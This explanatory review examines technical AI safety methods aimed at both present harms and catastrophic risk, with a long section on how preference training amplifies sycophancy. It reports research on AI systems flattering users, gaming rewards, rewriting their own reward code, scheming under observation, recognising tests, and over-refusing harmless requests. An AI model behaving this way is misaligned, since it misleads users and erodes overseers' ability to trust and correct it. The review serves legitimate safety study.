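# Technical AI safety methods that reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk

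## Present harms, catastrophic risks and the test a shared fix must pass

Technical AI safety is the work of making AI systems less harmful by changing how they are trained, what is allowed into and out of them, or how they are monitored and tested. Part of this work addresses damage that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination or false statements. Another part addresses disasters that have not happened, such as an epidemic engineered with a chatbot's help or an AI system that people can no longer control. Several methods are supposed to help with both: training on human preferences, honesty training, edits to a model's internal activity, monitoring, filtering, benchmarks, and red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which a system fails. Whether any of them does is an empirical question.

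### Two kinds of damage

A present harm is damage that AI systems do to people now, such as discrimination, misleading flattery, false statements or loss of privacy. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, point to two well-documented cases, neither of which required a malicious user. A health algorithm in everyday use under-referred Black patients, and language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect.

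Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible damage, caused either by people misusing AI or by AI systems acting against human control. Misuse could involve someone with little training in biology getting enough practical help from a chatbot to make and release a dangerous pathogen. For loss of control, the mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI system whose aims differ from those of its makers behaves well only while it is too weak to win a conflict with them. Researchers now use the word "scheming" for this pattern of complying under observation in order to pursue other goals later.

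### How a chat model is made

Most of these methods act on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, at different stages of their development and use.

A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the real next word a little more likely. The model gains a great deal of knowledge this way, along with whatever prejudice the text contained. It is not yet an assistant, because it will continue whatever text it is given, whether that is a recipe or an insult.

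Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying ones the developer supplies. Each answer gets a score from human raters, a second model that predicts human ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. It reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior the scorer did not detect.

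Safety researchers can study a trained model through its activations and its chain of thought. Activations are the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. The parameters stay fixed once training ends, but the activations differ for every input, and researchers can read or alter them. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. People can read it, but it may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of the computation that produced the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It tests only the model's outward behavior, and researchers use it to compare two models, or one model before and after a change.

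### Why catastrophe needs proxy measures

Researchers can measure the effect of changing a hospital's algorithm by counting referrals before and after, but they cannot test a safeguard against an engineered epidemic this way. There are no past cases to count, nobody may cause one as an experiment, and the first real case could do irreversible damage. Scheming is also hard to test for, because a system that behaves well when observed will pass the test meant to catch it. Häggström thought in 2024 that this was already becoming a serious obstacle to evaluating the most advanced models.

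Researchers cannot observe a catastrophic failure, so they rely on proxy measures, which are test results that stand in for one. To study scheming, they might give a model a simulated office task where it could withhold or distort important information, and count how often it does. To study weapons risk, they might score a model's answers to questions about dangerous biology.

Every proxy relies on an inference from the test to the disaster. If a model conceals less in a simulated office, it may have become less inclined to conceal things, or it may have recognised the test. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the literature on AI ethics with that on AI safety in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and found that researchers in both fields worry about what such scores establish. They cite a complaint from AI ethics that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they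 are supposed to measure. They also cite a warning from AI safety that probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, may detect the wrong thing. For example, a probe built to detect truthfulness may instead detect something like the presence of a "not" in the sentence.

Tests of present harm are also imperfect proxies. A quiz about stereotypes, for example, is very different from a hiring decision. But researchers can compare quiz results with actual hiring decisions, whereas they have no such outcomes to check a proxy for catastrophe against.

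### The three-part test

A method deserves to be called a shared fix when the evidence for it has three parts:

1. a measured fall in a present harm;
2. a measured fall in a proxy for catastrophic failure;
3. a check for worsening elsewhere.

Plausible arguments that one method reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk are easy to make, but they can't replace measurement. For example, training a model not to flatter its users could plausibly make it less likely to deceive its developers, which is a reason to test for both effects. The evidence is much stronger when both problems decrease in the same model after the same change. If one team reduces bias in one model and another team reduces concealment in a different model, perhaps with a different version of the technique, their results don't show that a single intervention does both.

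The test includes a check for worsening because safeguards sometimes cause harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech biased language models against marginalised groups. Silva and Oduro list several more papers, published between 2020 and 2025, on detoxification, hate-speech classifiers and alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend). The people harmed in these cases were often speakers of African American English. Some of these conflicts may be unavoidable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a mathematical proof that learning that is both private and robust to attack is harder than learning that is only one of the two.

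A cruder side effect is over-refusal, or declining or blocking harmless requests. A model that refused every request would score well on most tests of bias and weapons knowledge but would be useless. A study that reports only the intended improvement therefore leaves the third part of the test unresolved. How much of one harm to accept in order to reduce another is a separate question, and answering it also requires measuring these side effects.

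### How the two research communities came apart

Studies that measure both present harms and catastrophic risk are hard to find, partly because different researchers study each. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent machine could end humanity. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into a list of engineering problems. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, social studies of technology and applied ethics, and concentrated on fairness and accountability in systems already in use. When something goes wrong, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for the social inequality that the system has absorbed and is repeating on a larger scale.

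Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted badly to talk of superintelligence. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, had called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described two seemingly separate communities and called the supposed disconnect between their subjects a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape how later ones turn out, and that people working on today's problems could use forecasting by those focused on long-term concerns.

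*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. An issue can easily be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Injustice from present-day algorithms, for example, might have lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality. Such injustice also fits awkwardly into any two-way division of harms, including the one between present harm and catastrophic risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels led people to argue past each other. For instance, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

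The attempts at peacemaking failed. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently started working on AI safety, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought the two fields were more or less the same, but had since learned that they "despise each other". Häggström, who recounts the remark, considers it exaggerated but partly true. Complaints surged after two open letters on extinction risk in the spring of 2023. By then the old labels were also outdated, since many people in the field expected the decisive advances within ten years, which is too soon to call the long term. Others object to dividing the debate into two camps. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the division a false binary, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR,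 likewise describes a range of competing voices.

### Three counts of the gap

Three recent studies have tried to measure the separation. Each counts something different, and each headline number needs some care.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's ideas. They gathered 3,555 papers released up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full output of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no such conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work, plus papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (whether it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (whether it joins the two fields' concerns in one framework). It gave 95.4% of the papers low scores on both, which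 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement.

That is less damning than it sounds, because a paper that cites the other field only in passing still counts as disengaged, and 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers refer to the other field. Researchers writing about a narrow technical problem also have no special reason to address a neighbouring field's arguments. The scoring is somewhat unreliable too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the later figures don't measure independent agreement.

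Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 people who had at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of the links are between researchers in the same camp. Chains of co-authors also connect the two camps less closely than chance would predict, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other, against 21.5% when the camp labels are shuffled at random.

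Still, 51% of those 4,564 authors had papers that matched keywords from both lists, which suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small group connects the fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors carry 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure is 86.4% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is apparently typical of co-author networks. The higher-than-chance separation between the camps is the more robust finding.

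The largest count covers what the research is about. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, again from 2020 to 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups even once, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts.

Some of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on highly capable systems that are misaligned, misused or out of control. Under their rules, most work on bias in language models counts as ethics, and a mention of catastrophic risk alone does not count as a mention of harm to people. They acknowledge that "race research is classified as ethics" is partly true by construction, so they also recorded, independently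 of the class, which vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, 3 described the harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers, a result that also depends little on the safety and ethics labels.

Two of Silva and Oduro's other findings bear directly on the three-part test. First, safety research has little evidence from outside the laboratory. Automated metrics appear in 93.8% of safety papers, data from human participants in 1.1% and data from deployed systems in 0.8%, compared with 68.5%, 9.8% and 4.8% of ethics papers. Second, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy system in check), while interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up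 72%. Much safety research, then, develops general-purpose techniques without measuring either present or catastrophic harm very directly. The 1.3% probably understates the attention to catastrophic risk, because Silva and Oduro leave out preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the newest safety work appears.

### The quarrel over priorities

Critics of catastrophic-risk research mostly argue that it crowds out work on present harms. Talent, money and attention are limited, and whatever goes to a speculative disaster is unavailable to people whom AI systems are hurting today, many of them from marginalised groups. In effect, these people are told to wait until somebody solves a problem that may never arise. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a political version of the argument in an interview in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*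 (October 2026). She argued that company leaders promote their products as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable they are, while lobbying to regulate themselves, and she called the result "regulatory capture".

The evidence on whether safety work crowds out ethics work is mixed. Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, cites two studies from 2023. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics appeared to grow substantially in the months after the open letters. The other, an experiment, found that people became more supportive of work on ethics problems after reading about safety concerns. He regards neither as conclusive. Silva and Oduro's own figures point in a similar direction. Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers between 2020 and 2025, while ethics held steady at 5% to 7%, although its share at the general machine-learning and language conferences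 fell to 4.2%. None of this evidence shows how ethics would have fared without the boom in safety.

Company rules probably offer better evidence of crowding out. Leading developers publish frameworks that specify which test results oblige them to act, and Silva and Oduro observe that the frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. Because the frameworks influence which evaluations companies build, an omission from them could matter more than conference papers do.

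People on the safety side reply that extinction outweighs everything else. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, ranks the threats in the same order without dismissing present harms. He has called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Silva and Oduro quote only the first part of that sentence, while Häggström quotes it in full.

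The argument from extinction works only if the risk is real and research today can reduce it. Häggström argues that the risk is real because machines far more capable than people are possible, may arrive fairly soon, and may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless somebody takes great care. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic, has dismissed the idea as a "ghost story". Silva and Oduro argue instead that the comparison lets a narrow group decide what counts as a catastrophe, and that the accumulated harm to Black people already is one. Their objection would stand even if Häggström were right about the machines.

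A technical method can avoid some of this disagreement. If a change to a model makes it both less discriminatory and less prone to scheming, people who disagree about which matters more can all support it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, proposed something similar for AI policy, borrowing from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it.

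Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study opaque models, poor benchmarks, malicious use, and systems that fail when conditions change. But a shared problem may still need two solutions, because a tool built for one field's purpose may not work for the other's. For example, ethics researchers often want explanations of opaque models that people can act on after an automated decision has gone against them, while safety researchers want to understand and control the models' internal workings.

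The two fields come closest on how to teach a system what people value. Only 59 of the 3,555 papers both engage seriously with the other field and combine its concerns with their own. About a quarter of those 59 deal with reward models, which predict the answers people would prefer, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with robustness against attack, a topic in a fifth of the disengaged papers. The fields also clash over reward models, which come up in 12 of the 32 papers that confront the other field directly. Those papers dispute whether anyone can combine many people's conflicting values into a single training target.

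## Training on human preferences, and how it produces flattery

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The reward models that AI ethics and AI safety researchers argue over are part of this procedure. RLHF looks like it could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, since a model that does what people want should neither insult them today nor resist them later. But people like agreement, so a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of truth or good judgment.

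### From ratings to a trained model

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) describe the standard procedure in *More RLHF, More Trust?* and apply it to small models. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers. The developer then collects comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Li and colleagues used about 100,000 comparisons.

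Next the developer trains the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and ranks competitors from head-to-head contests. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

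The predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.2 gives 55%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The resulting model imitates the raters imperfectly. The one Li and colleagues used picked the same answer as the rater in 69% of comparisons not used in its training.

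The last step is reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the scores. Maximising the score without limit could push the assistant into odd text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

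$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the model gives to a prompt $x$. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and is zero if they have not changed. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. When it is larger, the objective penalises drift less and training pushes harder toward high scores.

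Here $\beta$ always means pressure, but other papers use it for the opposite. Li and colleagues, for instance, multiply the penalty by $\beta$ instead of dividing by it, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas holds the model close to its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the raters' comparisons.

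### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues studied when this procedure makes a model more sycophantic. The objective above has an exact solution, in which training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, the exponentiated reward, and divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. $Z$ is the average multiplier across the starting model's answers.

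Now let $g$ be any behavior we care about, with $g=1$ for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and $g=0$ for one that doesn't. After training, the average of $g$ is the starting model's average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves

$$\text{change in } g \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when answers that show the behavior have larger multipliers on average than answers that don't. Whether an answer is true affects its multiplier only through the reward. So RLHF increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when, among the answers the starting model would already give, those that agree have larger multipliers on average than those that don't.

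Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 1.2 and every correction 1.0. At pressure 1, the multipliers are $e^{1.2}\approx 3.32$ and $e^{1.0}\approx 2.72$. The covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (3.32-2.72)\approx 0.126$ and $Z$ is about 2.90, so the agreement rate rises by 0.126/2.90, or 4.4 points, to 34.4%. At pressure 5, the multipliers are about 403 and 148, and the agreement rate is 53.8%.

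Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.2 means raters choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, a preference that someone reading the ratings could easily miss. But with enough optimization pressure, that gap turns a model that usually corrects people into one that usually agrees with them.

The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. If the model almost always corrects a certain mistake, training has very few agreeing answers to reinforce, and the model's behavior barely changes. Flattery should therefore grow most on questions where the starting model sometimes agrees with the mistake and sometimes corrects it.

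At very high optimization pressure, the exponential gives enormous weight to the few best-scoring answers. Corrections can then become less likely despite a higher average score, if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. Similarly, the learned reward can favor correction even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, if they overwhelmingly reject agreement in the rest.

### What reward models prefer in practice

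The theory leaves open how often real reward models favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a user's mistaken view, such as a hesitant "I think the answer is X", to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

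The reward models favored correction on most prompts. But every question had a known right answer, so this is a poor result for a signal meant to steer models toward good answers.

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the gap predicts behavior. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N that applies optimisation pressure without further training. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward models favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with full RLHF was also more sycophantic than it had been before the preference step.

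Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with the user. A rater may prefer the answer that is kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistake. The second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, so the researchers conjecture that collecting ratings this way produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters, but they did not test this.

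Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example above, the penalty is 0.2, so both kinds of answer score 1.0 and agreement stays at 30% whatever the pressure. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what else RLHF teaches.

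The penalty stops agreement from rising above 30% but doesn't lower it below that level. It also requires a detector that recognises when an answer endorses a false belief, including one the user only implies. Any detector makes errors, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them, for instance by endorsing the belief in words the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

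*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports a related method that was actually used to train models. It replaces the single reward with five terms: resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the supplied context, consistency of position, suppression of agreement, and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell in all five models trained this way. It fell by up to 17 points on an existing benchmark in which users hint at an answer in a way the training had not included.

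### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI saw by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

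OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. These ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be worst.

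OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests of deception and false statements mostly to follow progress.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The measures included the same thumbs that the update had rewarded in training, so the trial could hardly have exposed a model that was too eager for them.
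- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, however, and did not flag sycophancy as such.

OpenAI then trusted the good metrics over a few people's unease, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when it can measure them only by proxy.

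OpenAI wrote this explanation of its own mistake within a week and described it as an early assessment. It gave no figures for how sycophantic the update was and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. The account is convincing on why the checks failed, but it is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

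Sycophancy is more than a minor nuisance because people mostly don't see through it, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in the *Science* paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, endorsed something that a user had done or proposed to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

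One poster had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to the news site The Decoder, the most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effect on users. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute taken from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

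| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, though they are still notable for a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

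Two plausible safeguards did not help. Replies in a neutral, machine-like tone influenced people as much as warm ones, and people who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less but were swayed just as much.

Participants preferred the flattery, which is the more awkward result for anyone who trains models on human ratings. They rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. If people like these participants supply the comparisons, the reward model will learn to score agreement with the user highly, and the damage will not show up in the ratings.

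Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the measured difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people humbler rather than the flattering one making them more stubborn. The study also measured what people said they would do about a conflict, not what they did. The effects of months of use could be larger or smaller.

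Flattery also lowers accuracy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then told them they were wrong and asked them to reconsider. Depending on the model, 13–27.5% of all trials went from a right answer to a wrong one. Average accuracy was 6.3 points lower than when the models were asked once. That drop is smaller than the changed answers imply, since about 19% of trials went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by some 13 points. Accuracy fell in all six models, so the direction is clear, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of the drop.

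### What the supervised step contributes

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested whether preference training damages anything besides honesty toward users, using four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on a general collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested them before training, after the supervised step, and after the preference step. They ran the preference step in two versions, one with a reward model and one with DPO.

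| What they measured | Average change | Step mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | improved by 31% | both |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | rose by 150% | supervised |
| Truthfulness | fell by 25% | supervised |
| Leaking private information | rose by 12% | preference |
| Toxic language | little change | neither |

These are all relative changes. For example, the share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 57% to about 39%.

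A greater readiness to say yes could explain both the improvement in moral recognition and the rise in bias, more simply than a trade-off between the two. To measure bias, Li and colleagues showed the models stereotyped statements, asked whether they agreed, and counted how often they said yes. To measure moral recognition, they asked whether an action was against human morality, and the right answer was yes in all 983 cases. Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy caused the rise in bias. They explain the privacy leaks similarly, since the user asks the model to keep something secret and then asks for it, and the model complies with the latest request.

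There is good reason to doubt that the figures describe current models. The models tested were tiny by today's standards, and the comparisons contained nothing aimed specifically at bias, truthfulness or privacy. Li and colleagues expected larger models to follow the same trends but tested none, and they note that leading developers add rule-based rewards and safety-labelled data to prevent such failures. A current model may well reject a crude stereotype when asked about it directly, but it may still show bias in less direct tests.

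The claim that the supervised step plays a large role has held up better. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model versions from five open families, from the pretrained model through each later stage, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

One form of flattery is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model tested did this before any training on human ratings, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this is not really deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

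The other is giving in when a user objects to an answer, which mostly appeared during later training. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models usually kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the models with later training switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right.

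This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The preference step then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Flattery therefore comes partly from pretraining and partly from the demonstrations, and the preference step can increase or reduce it, so the common claim that RLHF causes flattery is too simple. This is compatible with the covariance result, in which training multiplies tendencies the starting model already has. Yao and colleagues tested mainly models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

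They also found a flaw in the usual measure of sycophancy, which counts how often a model changes its answer. Later training made the models much more confident in their answers, right or wrong, so a model can change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight as before. A claimed cure for sycophancy may therefore have only made the model stubborn, in which case it will look honest on this test but also resist users who correct its mistakes.

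Removing flattering examples from the ratings may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference training can produce sycophantic agreement even from data that seem neutral. It also cites evidence that agreement and flattery correspond to separate patterns in a model's activations. If so, fixing one could leave the other in place.

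### Whether curing flattery would reduce gaming

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, connects these present harms to catastrophic risk. A model does this when it gets a high score without doing what its developers intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. If a very capable model gamed the systems meant to supervise it, people could lose the ability to correct it. The rate of reward hacking in test tasks therefore serves as a proxy for loss of control.

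There are good conceptual reasons to think that flattery and reward hacking are related. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which the assistant exploits a reward model that has learned to associate agreement with high ratings. A model that doesn't flatter might be less likely to exploit its grading in general.

The measured link between flattery and more serious gaming is weak. Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for mild gaming, including flattery, occasionally leads to more serious gaming. There is much less evidence that removing flattery from an ordinary model makes it game its grading less, and several results suggest that either can change without the other. None of the studies below ran the most direct test, which would be to train flattery out of a current model and count its grading exploits before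 and after.

The idea comes largely from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues. They trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, starting with sycophancy. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite the code that computed their reward, which the models had not encountered in training. Some did, although in fewer than 1% of trials. Retraining the models not to game, or adding harmlessness training, did not eliminate the behavior.

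Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded this experiment along with 18 other studies. They judged its evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning that it points toward the risk but has serious limitations. The main limitation is that the series of training tasks was artificial, and nobody knows whether ordinary training would have the same effect. The experiment is also of limited use for the question here, because it mostly shows what happens when developers reward gaming, and the partial remedy it tested did not fully work.

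*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a later experiment that isolated flattery. Researchers fine-tuned models on sycophantic answers, then tested them for falsehoods, compliance with harmful requests and deception. Scores for misbehavior rose by less than 5 points. This small increase suggests that making models less sycophantic may not reduce other misbehavior much, though the tests did not include gaming.

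The same models became better at recognising that they were being tested. The paper's explanation is that some apparent scheming in experiments is sycophancy toward the researchers, in which the model acts out what they seem to be looking for. If this is right, reducing flattery could improve a model's score on a proxy for scheming without making the model safer.

Learning to hack rewards seems to lead to other misaligned behavior more readily than learning to flatter does. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became more broadly misaligned as they learned to hack their rewards, even after training on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The two papers used different methods and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive.

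Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, give more direct evidence that training can reduce gaming while increasing sycophancy. Their paper, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studies consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers when the wording of a question or the way of sampling an answer changes. They applied seven versions of it to 108 models they had deliberately made faulty, some sycophantic and others prone to gaming. The version with the largest effect cut gaming by 55 points and raised sycophancy by 19. Gaming also fell and sycophancy rose when they selected training answers with an ordinary reward model.

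Their explanation is that sycophancy is a stable habit, because a flattering answer looks much the same however the question is phrased, whereas gaming takes a different form in each task. Training for consistency therefore strengthens sycophancy and disrupts gaming.

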